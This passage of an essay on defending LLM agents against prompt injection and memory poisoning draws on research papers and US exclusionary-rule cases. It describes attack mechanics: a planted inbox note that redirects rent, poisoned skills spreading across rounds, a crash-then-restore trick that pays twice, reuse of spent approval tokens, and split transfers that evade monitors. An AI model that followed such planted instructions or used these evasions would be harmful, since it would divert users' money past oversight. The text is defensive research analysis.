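The proof doesn't establish that such pairs always exist. An authenticated approval from the department head or a quick question to the user would let the agent tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, but expect attackers to find claims that the available checks don't cover. Their argument is strongest for an agent that can't ask anyone.

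### Tracing each argument to someone entitled to decide it

Another approach is to trace the parts of an action back to their sources. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, describe ProvenanceGuard, which makes three checks before an agent changes anything:

1. The tool must suit the current step of the task. An agent asked to request $30 from Daniel should not call a tool that sends him money.
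2. The context must support each argument that the agent should have taken from it, such as an amount or a recipient. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
3. The context must leave only one reasonable action. If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so it should ask.

A language model makes most of these judgments. In the last check, it doesn't see the proposed action, which makes it less likely to rationalise the agent's choice. The rule for arguments is

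$$\forall (p,v) \in a \;\; \exists\, e \in E(q,h) : \text{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e)$$

Here $a$ is the set of arguments to be checked, each with a name $p$ and a value $v$. The set $E(q,h)$ contains every fact in the user's request $q$ or the history of tool results $h$, and each value must have support from at least one of those facts.

She and colleagues compared the system with a single prompt that asked a model whether the action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models:

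| Result | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, mostly unclear requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, office tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful office runs interrupted (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Properly aligned runs interrupted (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |

ProvenanceGuard's gain over the single prompt was large on unclear requests and held for every model. It was less consistent on office tasks, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed slightly more misaligned runs with ProvenanceGuard. The sample of aligned runs is too small to rule out a real increase in unnecessary interruptions. The checks averaged 3.6 model calls per case.

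The researchers deliberately left planted instructions out of all these tests. This matters because, under the rule for arguments, the history $h$ includes everything the inbox search returned, so the planted note counts as evidence for account B. The system traces a value to a source but doesn't check whether that source had any right to supply it. It also relies on the agent's own plan to identify the current step, and the note may have influenced that plan.

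In the rent example, the third check might still help, because the context contains both account A and account B. The model could find two reasonable readings of the request and stop the payment to account B, but it could stop a payment to account A for the same reason. If the user had never typed an account number, account B would be the only one in the context, and the payment to it would probably pass.

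Some designs discussed earlier track authority as well as origin. Xu, Xiao and colleagues' memory system prevents a claim from gaining authority when a model rewrites it, and the witnessed-request gate limits what counts as the user's words. The table compares these approaches on the rent example, using inferences from the designs rather than test results.

| Payment | Replay with the search results deleted | ProvenanceGuard | Check that only the user's words carry authority |
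|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to account A | Allows | May ask the user | Allows |
| Deposit, account from the agency's genuine email | Blocks | Allows | Asks the user |
| Deposit, account from a forged agency email | Blocks | Allows | Asks the user |
| Rent to account B | Blocks | May ask the user | Asks the user |

None of the three treats the genuine deposit differently from the forged one. Doing so would require a record of what the user delegated and to whom, and proof of who sent the email. The user decided to book a plumber and let the agency choose which one. The account number is a fact about the plumber, not a decision, so the agency needs to be a reliable source for it but doesn't need authority over the user's money.

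An operator could therefore allow the deposit if the mail system authenticates the agency as the sender, the account belongs to the plumber the agency recommended, and the amount is within a limit the user has set. If any of these is missing, the agent should ask the user. Authentication would not help if a criminal had taken over the agency's email account, so for a large deposit the user should call the plumber to confirm the account number, using a phone number that didn't come from the email.

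## What has to be undone when contamination is discovered late?

Most of the checks described so far work best before the money leaves the account. In the fifth action of the rent example, the agent paid account B a month after it read the planted note, and the operator may not find out until the real landlord asks for the rent. By then the operator has to deal with the payment, the memory entry that led to it, and anything else the note has affected since.

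### Back to the note, and forward again

Suppose the operator kept full logs. The payment log shows that the rent went to account B. In that session, the agent's context contained a request to pay the rent, with no account number, and a memory entry that listed B as the landlord's account. The memory system's log shows that the agent wrote the entry a month earlier, a few steps after it searched the inbox. The results of that search include the note.

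This trail explains one payment. To find the rest of the damage, the operator has to start again from the note and work forward to its descendants, which are all the things derived from it. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, list places where one memory item can leave traces: conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn from experience, stores it shares with other agents, and audit records. The note about the rent could have left descendants like these:

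| Descendant | How it could send more money to account B |
|---|---|
| Summary of the first session | A later session reads it and saves the number again |
| Payee list in a file | Another program pays from the list |
| Learned skill for paying the rent | The agent repeats the procedure every month |
| Message to a housemate's agent | The housemate's share goes to B too |
| Standing order at the bank | The bank pays without the agent |

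A search for the account number finds exact copies, but not a skill that contains only an instruction to use the account in the landlord's latest message. To find that skill, the operator needs a record of what the agent used to write each item, made at the time of writing.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, keep this record as a graph. Every memory, claim, plan, tool call and result is a point, and an arrow runs from each item to whatever the agent based on it. If $F$ is the set of memories known to be bad, the items that may need repair are

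$$A_0 = \bigcup_{m \in F} \operatorname{Reach}(r(m))$$

where $r(m)$ is normally the step that produced the memory $m$, and $\operatorname{Reach}$ collects everything the arrows lead to from there. Coming later is not enough to create an arrow, so the calendar invitation stays out of $A_0$ unless the agent used the note to write it.

Cleanup depends on an accurate record of which items influenced which. If the record omits a dependency, a contaminated item stays in place, and if it lists a false one, the operator discards good work. A note can also sway an agent that never cites it, and the record won't show that influence.

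### What deleting the source leaves behind

The obvious repair is to delete the bad memory entry. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of repair on an agent that learns by writing short notes, called skills, about how to do things. After each round of work, the agent wrote new skills with the existing ones in its context, so a mistake in one skill could pass into later ones. Over five rounds on 50 command-line tasks, performance improved until round 3 and then fell. The researchers then removed eight harmful skills from the final collection, and in a separate test also removed the skills descended from those eight.

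| Skills available to the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Round 3 (105 skills) | 62.3% |
| Round 5 (179 skills) | 50.0% |
| Round 5 without the eight harmful source skills | 51.7% |
| Round 5 without the source skills or their descendants | 56.7% |

Deleting the sources recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Deleting the descendants as well recovered 6.7 points in total, leaving 5.6 unrecovered. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a version control system, had led to two more skills, for merging and rebasing. Both remained after the original was deleted, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks in a separate test set.

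The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. With only 50 tasks, the 95% intervals for the scores are about 30 points wide, so a gain of 1.7 points could easily be chance. The faulty skills were also the agent's own mistakes, and an attacker might plant one that spreads more widely, or a narrow one that hardly spreads.

Shang and colleagues call the contamination irreversible, which seems too strong. The skills are only text, so an operator who had kept a copy of the round 3 collection could restore it and would presumably get the earlier performance back. The operator would lose the 74 skills added since then, including the good ones. The remaining loss probably came from harmful skills, or harmful combinations of skills, that the tracing did not connect to the original eight.

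The researchers could remove every descendant in this experiment because they had records that working systems generally lack. Existing skill libraries don't record which skills the agent was reading when it wrote a new one. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe an exception, Zep Agent Skills, which links each skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system withdraws the dependent skills from search until they are repaired.

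### Redoing only the affected work

Restoring an old copy loses the good work done since, and deleting only the contaminated item leaves whatever was derived from it. Selective recomputation is a compromise. The operator removes everything that depends on the contaminated item, redoes the legitimate steps that were removed, and leaves the rest alone.

Operating-system researchers developed this approach to recover from break-ins. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, which records a detailed graph of what each action on a computer read and changed. After a break-in, Retro rolls back the direct effects of the attacker's action, then reruns the legitimate actions those effects influenced. A user's document survives, but a program that read a file the attacker had altered runs again with the correct file.

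A coarse graph produces false dependencies. Suppose an intruder adds an account to the file that lists a computer's users. Every later login reads that file and so appears to depend on the break-in, even though the entries for honest users never changed. Retro reduces this problem by describing objects and actions at several levels of detail, so that a login can depend on one user's entry instead of the whole file.

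False dependencies are a form of over-tainting, and they are a serious problem for agents because a model often reads a lot of text to write a little. Lin, Hao and colleagues report results for LinEra, a memory system that counts everything the model could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. An agent that builds its memories from small pieces of text therefore loses much less when contaminated text has to be deleted.

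Wang, Yu and colleagues apply selective recomputation to an agent's memory and actions:

1. The system deletes the memories known to be bad and follows the arrows to everything that may depend on them.
2. It keeps any affected claim, plan or answer that also has support from an item outside the affected set.
3. It marks the remaining steps as invalid, and reruns those that could affect the final answer.

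The second step resembles the independent source doctrine, though the researchers don't make the comparison. Their test is too loose for payments, because it can keep a whole item when a clean source supports only part of it. A travel plan with a destination and a budget survives if a clean source supports only the destination. By the same rule, a plan to pay the rent could survive because last month's statement supports the amount, even if the account number came from the note.

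The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support cases. They told the system which memories were bad. To see whether repairs lasted, they repeated the last request in each case where the agent had recovered, using a fresh session with the repaired memory.

| Repair | Correct answer after repair | Failure returned in the fresh session | Average model calls |
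|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Selective recomputation | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Same deletions, but rerun every step that can be rerun | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Selective recomputation corrected the immediate answer as often as the full rerun, with about a quarter of the model calls, but the failure recurred almost four times as often. Because rent is due every month, the full rerun's more lasting repair is worth the extra calls.

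The test provides less evidence about cleaning up derived memories than its design suggests. The system evaluated 143 of them for removal and removed none, and 141 had other support. The results therefore mostly measure how the system deletes known faults and reruns steps. The test did not cover the hard part of the rent case, which is finding faults that nobody has listed.

### How a restored checkpoint can pay twice

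Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that an operator can return to after a failure. Restoring one from before the inbox search removes the bad memory and all its descendants inside the agent. But as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, emphasise, the outside world doesn't go back with it. In a simplified version of their notation, an agent restored at time $t_r$ to a checkpoint from time $t_0$ continues from

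$$\hat{X} = (s_{t_0},\; W_{t_r})$$

where $s$ is the agent's state and $W$ is the state of the world. The agent has forgotten the payment, but the bank has not.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a thief could exploit this. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, who also runs a service that confirms receipts. After the transfer, Bob's service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again.

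Banks normally catch repeated requests by their reference number, which works when a program retries with the same number. A language model generates a new request with a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. In the researchers' tests with a simulated bank, all ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Wu and colleagues also produced a double payment on LangGraph, a widely used agent framework.

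Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also give it back a permission it has already used. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the token and has it delete a different customer's data. Both attempts worked when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but every attempt failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

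Partial restores can cause new problems. Some coding tools can restore a project's files but leave the agent's history unchanged. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that it is clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the record, the agent may release the malware as verified software. An operator who restored an old payee list but kept a later note saying "payees checked" would make the same mistake. Lin, Hao and colleagues add that restoring an agent's memory must not undo deletions or withdrawals of permission made after the checkpoint. Otherwise, an account number that the user had told the agent to forget could return.

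The remedy is to record irreversible effects somewhere that the restore doesn't touch. Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every such action. After a restore, it compares each new call with the log:

- If the call means the same as a logged one, the program returns the old result without acting again.
- If the call differs in substance, for instance in the recipient, the program blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.
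- If the call reuses a spent permission, the program warns the agent before it tries.

A language model makes the comparison because reference numbers and timestamps change between runs. It could misjudge a call, or an attacker could mislead it. The researchers have not yet built the program. For rent, it would be safer to require an exact match on payee and amount, as in a replay, and also on the rental period. The log also has to record who received the money. If it showed only that the agent had paid May's rent, the restored agent would never pay the landlord, even if the money had gone to someone else.

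Even a safe restore often fails to fix the problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These were ordinary failures, not attacks, but a planted note still in the inbox would likewise mislead the restored agent again.

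### Repair across several agents

If the agent has told a housemate's agent about account B, cleaning up one agent is not enough. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) addresses this problem in intrusion recovery. It extends Retro's method to break-ins that spread between machines by tracking dependencies across the network as well as within each computer.

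Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, do something similar for groups of language-model agents that work in rounds:

1. The system draws a graph in which each point is one agent in one round. Lines connect the point to the same agent's next round and to any agent that used its messages.
2. A small model scores each agent's responses for risk. Starting from the riskiest points, a trained inspector model follows the lines and reads the messages, memories and tool results it finds there. It decides for itself when to stop.
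3. Another model judges which of the collected points are harmful. A harmful point with no harmful point leading into it counts as a source.
4. The system repairs each source, for example by cleaning a memory entry or generating a tool result again, and then reruns everything downstream in order.

The researchers tested four arrangements of agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, against planted instructions, poisoned memories and attacks through tools. The attacks had three rounds to spread before the defence, PropGuard, began. Depending on the setting, the attacks compromised between 23% and 56% of the agents without a defence and between 5% and 21% with PropGuard.

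Repairing the source also worked better than removing contaminated material. In one arrangement, the group withstood 83% to 97% of attacks with repair and rerunning, and 77% to 87% when the system only removed what it judged harmful. Removal probably did worse because the other agents also lost information they needed.

These tests mostly measured wrong or unsafe answers, and an agent can safely redo an answer. Rerunning an agent that had already paid someone would carry the same hazards as restoring a checkpoint. The method also depends on the inspector reaching the true source, because if it stops too early, the system repairs a descendant and leaves the source in place. Finally, the method assumes one operator can rerun every agent, but the user in the rent example can only warn the housemate.

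### How little of the field deals with repair

Researchers have paid much more attention to preventing contamination than to cleaning it up. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them, about 6%. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) catalogued 452 safeguards against attacks on agents and classed only 2 as recovery measures. This count understates the work on cleanup, because the paper counts memory cleanup and rollback separately, as corrective measures, and uses "recovery" for things like logging, revoking access and notifying those affected.

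Repair is also harder to demonstrate than an attack. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, while a recovery has to cover every place where the influence could become active again. The survey found little evidence on repairing what was derived from the contaminated material, or on whether repairs last once the agent resumes learning.

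### Repairing the payment made from memory

In the rent case, the operator should suspend the agent's payments and any standing order to account B before tracing anything, since more money could leave in the meantime, and then call the bank. Computer science lecture notes from the University of Washington distinguish selective replay, which works out what state the system should have been in, from compensation, such as cancelling orders after a stock market crash. Replay can't bring the money back, so the operator has to rely on compensation.

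The operator can remove the entry from the agent's memory, along with any entries derived from it. The note also has to be removed from the inbox, or at least from the part the agent can search. The record of the payment to B should stay but be marked as misdirected, so that it shows the agent that the money has gone and the landlord is still owed. The user can then confirm account A and approve a new payment.

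Before restoring the agent's access to payments, the operator should open a new session and ask the agent to prepare next month's rent payment without sending it. If the agent proposes account B, something derived from the contaminated input is still present.

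## Where does the comparison with courts break down?

Judges and operators have different reasons for distrust, and several legal rules make sense only for the judges' reasons. Before letting a repaired agent pay the rent again, the operator can phone the landlord and check the account number. If it is right, the payment can go ahead, whatever else the agent has read. A judge can't settle a dispute over an illegal search this way. A lab report that the powder in a bag is heroin doesn't make the bag admissible, because its admissibility never depended on what the powder was.

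### Excluding the true and blocking the harmful

In *Stone v. Powell* (1976), the US Supreme Court majority called physical evidence from illegal searches "typically reliable" and often the best indication of guilt or innocence. Courts still exclude such evidence when they think deterring illegal searches is worth losing it.

In *Hudson v. Michigan*, where police had entered a home a few seconds too early, the US Supreme Court weighed the deterrent value of excluding evidence against the harms of excluding it. The majority reasoned that the value of deterrence depends on how much officers gain by breaking the rule. A search without a warrant can produce evidence they could not get otherwise, but entering a few seconds early gains them very little. Among the harms, the majority counted the guilty defendants who would go free and the many claims that would follow. It also expected officers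 to wait too long at the door, giving suspects time to destroy evidence or prepare for violence. Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, replied that such harms accompany every use of the exclusionary rule, so the argument would count against having the rule at all.

An operator weighs different things than a court does. Blocking the payment to account B prevents a theft, so it would be worth doing even if it had no effect on future attackers.

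This difference weakens the comparison for attenuation more than for the other two doctrines. Courts admit evidence with a weak link to the violation partly because excluding it would do little to deter the police. An operator who allowed a contaminated payment because blocking it would not deter the attacker would lose the money. Independent source and inevitable discovery rely less on deterrence, because the test for both is whether the violation made any difference to obtaining the evidence.

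### Good faith and the out-of-date record

The US Supreme Court's *Herring v. United States* (2009) concerned an arrest based on an outdated database entry. In July 2004, an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, learned that Bennie Dean Herring had come to the sheriff's department. The investigator asked a clerk to check for arrest warrants, and neighbouring Dale County reported one in its database. He followed Herring, arrested him, and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his vehicle. A court had recalled the warrant five months earlier, but the database still listed it.

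The Court admitted the evidence by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that exclusion depends on whether it would deter the police and on how culpable they were, and he found only isolated negligence. Justia's *Narrowing Application of the Exclusionary Rule* traces this reasoning to a 1984 decision that admitted evidence because officers had reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved defective. Under *Herring*, the rule is meant for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and sometimes for recurring or systemic negligence.

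The payment made from memory closely parallels the investigator's reliance on the database. The agent looked up the landlord's account in its records, found account B and paid it. If the operator applied the good-faith exception, the payment would stand because the agent had used its records properly, but the thief would still have the rent. Good faith might help settle who should bear the loss afterwards, but it gives no reason to let the payment through.

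In *Herring*, the clerk asked Dale County to fax a copy of the warrant, and this request exposed the mistake within 10 to 15 minutes, but the investigator had already made the arrest. An agent that checks a saved account number only after paying would likewise discover a mistake too late to prevent the payment.

The distinction between isolated and systemic errors also helps the operator decide what to do next, though not whether to allow the payment itself. If one memory entry is wrong, the operator should correct it. If the agent regularly saves account numbers from emails without recording where they came from, the operator should stop all payments that rely on memory until someone fixes the problem.

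### Can severity replace flagrancy?

The flagrancy of police misconduct, one of the factors from *Brown*, has no useful counterpart in agents, but the severity of the possible harm might take its place. Courts will give up more evidence to deter worse misconduct, and an operator can reasonably accept more false alarms to prevent a worse loss. Severity is also easier to judge in advance, because a monitor can read the amount of a payment before it goes through, while the intentions of whoever wrote an email are usually unknown.

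An action's severity should determine how much doubt the operator tolerates, but it is not evidence of contamination. A $5,000 payment to an account the user typed is no more likely to come from a planted note than a $50 payment to the same account. A monitor that treated size as a sign of contamination would tend to block the user's largest legitimate payments.

An attacker can also make a severe harm look minor, for example by splitting a $1,500 transfer into fifty transfers of $30. Saving a memory entry moves no money, but the entry can misdirect the user's rent every month, so its severity has to include the later actions it makes possible.

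Small harms may also be part of a larger pattern. In a separate opinion in *Hudson*, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Kennedy wrote that a widespread pattern of early entries would be a reason for "grave concern", even though he agreed that the evidence in that case was admissible. A company that runs agents for many users can look for such patterns. If a thousand users' agents each paid $30 to the same new account on the same day, the company would have good reason to stop them all, even though one such payment would be unremarkable.

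### Who may object?

In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), police searched a suspected getaway car after a robbery and found a sawed-off rifle and rifle shells. The two defendants had been passengers and did not claim to own the car, the rifle or the shells. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not challenge the search, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal and a defendant who wants evidence excluded must prove that the search violated their own rights. The majority also argued against letting more people invoke the exclusionary rule, because every use of it keeps reliable evidence from the court.

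A similar limit would be a mistake for agents. If the user's agent passes account B on to a housemate's agent, the housemate's money is just as much at risk, although the attacker never wrote to the housemate. A monitor therefore has to follow contamination wherever it can do harm, including from one person's agent to another's. Without this limit, which is one of the ways courts keep taint from spreading too far, over-tainting is harder to avoid.

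Ownership still matters when someone has to approve a suspicious action. The user can accept the risk of sending their own rent to a new account, but they shouldn't be able to accept that kind of risk for a colleague whose private messages the agent is about to send to a stranger.

### Contamination that someone designed

The bales of marijuana in *Murray* did not change to suit the rules of evidence. A planted note can, because its author can revise it until it works. Suppose a check misses 1% of attacks. If an attacker can try 200 different notes, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

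$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and a check the attacker doesn't understand may resist many similar notes. But a low failure rate against a fixed set of attacks gives little assurance against someone who can keep trying.

Attenuation is the doctrine most vulnerable to this. Replay is also vulnerable when a plain false statement survives the rewriting. Independent-source checks are less vulnerable if they depend on when the text arrived and who sent it, because rewording the note changes neither.

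Police can plan around rules too. Justia's overview describes *United States v. Payner* (1980), in which federal agents flagrantly violated one person's rights to get evidence against another, knowing that the second person could not object. The Supreme Court held that federal courts could not exclude the evidence on that ground. But police officers are identifiable employees, and the majority in *Hudson* relied on lawsuits and internal discipline to restrain them. Those measures usually can't be used against the person who wrote a planted note.

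### Does anything an agent does count as a free choice?

Wong Sun's confession was admissible partly because he returned to the police voluntarily. In *United States v. Ceccolini* (1978), according to Justia, an illegal search led the police to a witness who was willing to testify. The Supreme Court admitted the testimony, reasoning that a willing witness, unlike an object, may well come forward anyway. A free choice can be enough to break the chain, though *Strieff* later confirmed that it isn't strictly necessary.

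An agent can also appear to reconsider. It might read the note, write several paragraphs weighing whether it is genuine, and decide to pay account B. Let $L$ be the landlord's true account and $D$ the agent's deliberation. The model produces $D$ from the context $H_t$, using fixed weights and perhaps some random sampling, so

$$\Pr(L \mid H_t, D) = \Pr(L \mid H_t)$$

Deliberation adds no evidence about where the landlord banks beyond what is already in the context. It may help the agent use that evidence better, for instance by noticing that the sender's address is slightly wrong. The agent may then catch a clumsy forgery, but more thought can't confirm that a convincing message is genuine. Random sampling doesn't help either, because a different draw might change the decision but would add no information about the landlord.

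Human choices have causes too, and the legal argument doesn't require otherwise. Wong Sun had been through a court hearing and had spent several days away from the police before he decided to return. An agent that chooses from the same context has had no comparable break from the note. The attacker did not control the model's training, which does help models refuse some planted instructions, but training doesn't provide that break.

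The equation also suggests that evidence not already in $H_t$ could break the chain. The agent could get such evidence by looking up the landlord's account in a signed lease that the attacker could not have edited, or by asking the user a clear question and getting an answer. The agent's decision to check is useful in both cases, but the reason to trust the payment is what the check found.

### Ruling in advance, and on everything

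Herring was arrested in July 2004, and the Supreme Court ruled on the evidence in January 2009. A monitor may have less than a second to rule on a payment, and often cannot reverse a mistake. It also has to make far more rulings than a court. If 10,000 users each give an agent one 40-step task a day, the monitor has to rule on 400,000 steps a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% would cause 4,000 unnecessary interruptions a day.

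The majority in *Hudson* observed that a court can easily establish whether officers had a warrant, but would find it hard to decide whether they had waited a reasonable time at the door. The same is true of checks on agents. Ordinary software can quickly establish whether a payee's account number appears in the user's message, but deciding whether an email's influence has become "too weak" requires judgment, and a language model that does this thousands of times a day will make many mistakes. This is another reason to rely less on attenuation. Replay is easier to automate but requires extra model calls, so it makes more sense for payments than for every calendar search.

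In other respects, the operator is better placed than a judge, because the operator can replay a step without the note or restart the agent from a clean context. The operator can also use a good log to check when each text arrived, while courts often have to rely on testimony from officers with an interest in the outcome. These advantages make inevitable discovery and independent source more useful for agents than in court, provided the log is complete and the agent can't alter it.

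Operators can also measure how well their rules work. According to the summary of the US Supreme Court's decision in *Stone v. Powell*, no empirical data supported the belief that excluding evidence deters police. An operator can test a rule on thousands of simulated attacks and ordinary tasks, count the harmful actions it allows and the legitimate ones it blocks, and change the rule the same day. The results may not hold against an attacker who adapts, but judges have seldom had even this much evidence.

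### Who should have to prove what?

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Rakas*, the defendants had the burden of showing that the search violated their own rights. That works only if someone knows about the violation and objects to it. Before the payment to account B, the user knows nothing about the planted note, so a monitor that allowed every payment nobody had objected to would allow this one.

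If the user can't recover a payment, it makes more sense to require evidence that the payment is uncontaminated. The compelled-testimony cases are a better model, since *Kastigar* requires prosecutors to show that their evidence has a legitimate source. An operator can often use the log to meet a similar burden.

How strong the evidence has to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that an action serves the attacker, $C_B$ the cost of blocking it if it is legitimate, and $C_A$ the cost of allowing it if it is not. Blocking has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)\,C_B < p\,C_A$, which gives

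$$p > \frac{C_B}{C_A + C_B}$$

The amounts below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Action | Cost if wrongly blocked | Cost if wrongly allowed | Block if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | $5 | $5 | 50% |
| Rent payment | $50 | $1,500 | 3.2% |

The threshold for the invitation matches the legal standard of "more likely than not", which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. For the rent, the operator should be about 97% sure that the payment is legitimate. Severity can explain this difference and flagrancy cannot, because a larger possible loss lowers the threshold for blocking without changing the estimate of $p$.

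The monitor can also ask the user. Suppose each question costs $1 of the user's time and the user always answers correctly. Asking about the rent is then the cheapest choice whenever $p$ is between about 0.07% and 98%. But if the user has grown tired of questions and approves half of the fraudulent payments, asking is cheapest only when $p$ is between about 0.13% and 6%, and above that the monitor should block the payment outright. Asking is therefore a poor substitute for blocking when the evidence of contamination is already fairly strong and the user isn't paying attention.

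The calculation depends on a good estimate of $p$, which is hard to make for a new kind of attack. A heavy burden of proof also makes it easy for attackers to cause trouble. Someone who can't steal the rent might still delay it by sending suspicious notes, so $C_B$ should include the harm from deliberate disruption. If the operator required the same strong proof for every action, including invitations, the result would be close to the strict rule.

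### Tainted training data

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, carry the poisonous-tree doctrine over to a different problem, the training of AI models on the output of other models. To win a copyright case, an author normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Suppose a developer trains a model on pirated novels, removes the recognisable passages from its output, and trains a second model on the rest. After several rounds, the latest model may owe a lot to the novels without producing anything that looks like them. Mukherjee and Chang call this copyright laundering, and propose the following test:

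1. A court finds that the training of the original model infringed copyright, and that fair use or another defence does not excuse it.
2. The copyright owner makes an initial showing that a later model is "principally derived" from the original. For example, the developer may have started from the original model's weights, or used its output as a material part of the training data.
3. The court then presumes that the later model is tainted, and the developer has to prove that this is more likely than not to be wrong.
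4. The developer can do this by documenting an independent and lawful training history. Alternatively, the developer can show that it has removed the original model's influence, either by retraining on clean data or by "unlearning" methods that outside experts can verify.

If the developer fails, the court chooses a remedy, which could be a royalty, an order to disable part of the model or, in exceptional cases, the model's destruction. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that copyright law currently has no such rule.

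The proposal keeps more of the original doctrine than agent monitoring can. AI developers are identifiable companies that choose their training data, so the threat of losing a model could deter them. The documented training history closely parallels an independent source. The burden of proof falls on the party with the records. Mukherjee and Chang point to a similar rule in US patent law, which may require a manufacturer to prove that it did not use a patented process.

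Attenuation works very differently, however. Mukherjee and Chang compare it to removing the original model's influence, but in their proposal neither time nor the number of intervening models is enough to end the taint. Extra rounds of training may be how the laundering works. They also reject cosmetic filtering as a cure, which fits the evidence on agents, where rewriting a planted note as a memory entry can hide its source without removing its effect.

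The legal scholar Mark Lemley had suggested that courts consider the wrongdoer's state of mind when deciding whether an infringement should taint a later product, along with the chance of detecting the infringement and the later product's own contribution. Mukherjee and Chang also set aside state of mind, because they argue that intent is too hard to establish when automated processes pass data through many models. Agent monitors have a similar reason to ignore flagrancy.

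Their ways of rebutting the presumption do not include inevitable discovery, so a developer cannot rebut it by arguing that lawful data would have produced an equally good model. This seems sensible, because almost any infringer could say that it would otherwise have bought a licence, and testing the claim might require retraining the model. But for an agent, a comparable test may take only one extra model call.

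The proposal requires the copyright owner to show derivation before the burden shifts, which is a weakness because the developer holds most of the evidence. Mukherjee and Chang expect court-ordered disclosure and transparency laws to help. They also respond to the objection that the rule would discourage innovation. They argue that it would move developers towards lawful data, but they don't estimate the cost. Small developers with incomplete records could find the presumption hard to rebut even if they had done nothing wrong.

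Two parts of the test would work badly for agents. A monitor can't wait for a formal finding that a note was planted before it holds a payment. The phrase "principally derived" would also exclude serious cases. A memory file with 200 honest entries and one false account number does not derive mainly from the planted note, but the next rent payment may depend entirely on that number. A better guide is Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of modular models, in which a court can find one component tainted and leave the others alone. For a payment, the components would be the payee, the amount and the date.

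### Why keep the comparison?

Many of these differences arise because courts exclude evidence to deter police, but judges disagree about whether deterrence is the rule's only purpose. In her dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Herring*, Justice Ginsburg described the rule as putting the government back in the position it would have been in without the illegal arrest and search. On this view, the comparison with agents is much closer, because the operator also wants to put the agent back in the position it would have been in without the contamination, and can pursue that aim without deterring or punishing anyone.

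Independent source and inevitable discovery fit this purpose well. They depend on whether the user supplied account A before the agent read the note and whether the agent would have paid that account anyway. These are questions of fact, and their answers don't depend on why someone is asking. Attenuation needs more changes, because an operator has to look for evidence that someone has checked the disputed fact, rather than consider how much time has passed or what the attacker intended.

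The cases are also a useful record of mistakes. A summary can mislead an operator much as the copied papers in *Silverthorne* could have misled a court. So can a warning label, like the police warnings in *Brown*, or an agent's explanation of its own actions, like the witness's denial in *Allen*. An engineer could discover these problems without reading any law, but the cases make them easier to anticipate.

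This defence of the comparison relies on Ginsburg's dissent in *Herring*, where the majority tied exclusion firmly to deterrence. Someone who uses it to apply the doctrines to agents is relying on a view of their purpose that the Court declined to adopt, and so can't cite the Court's authority as a reason to trust the doctrines. Each borrowed rule has to be justified by how well it stops attacks and lets legitimate work through.
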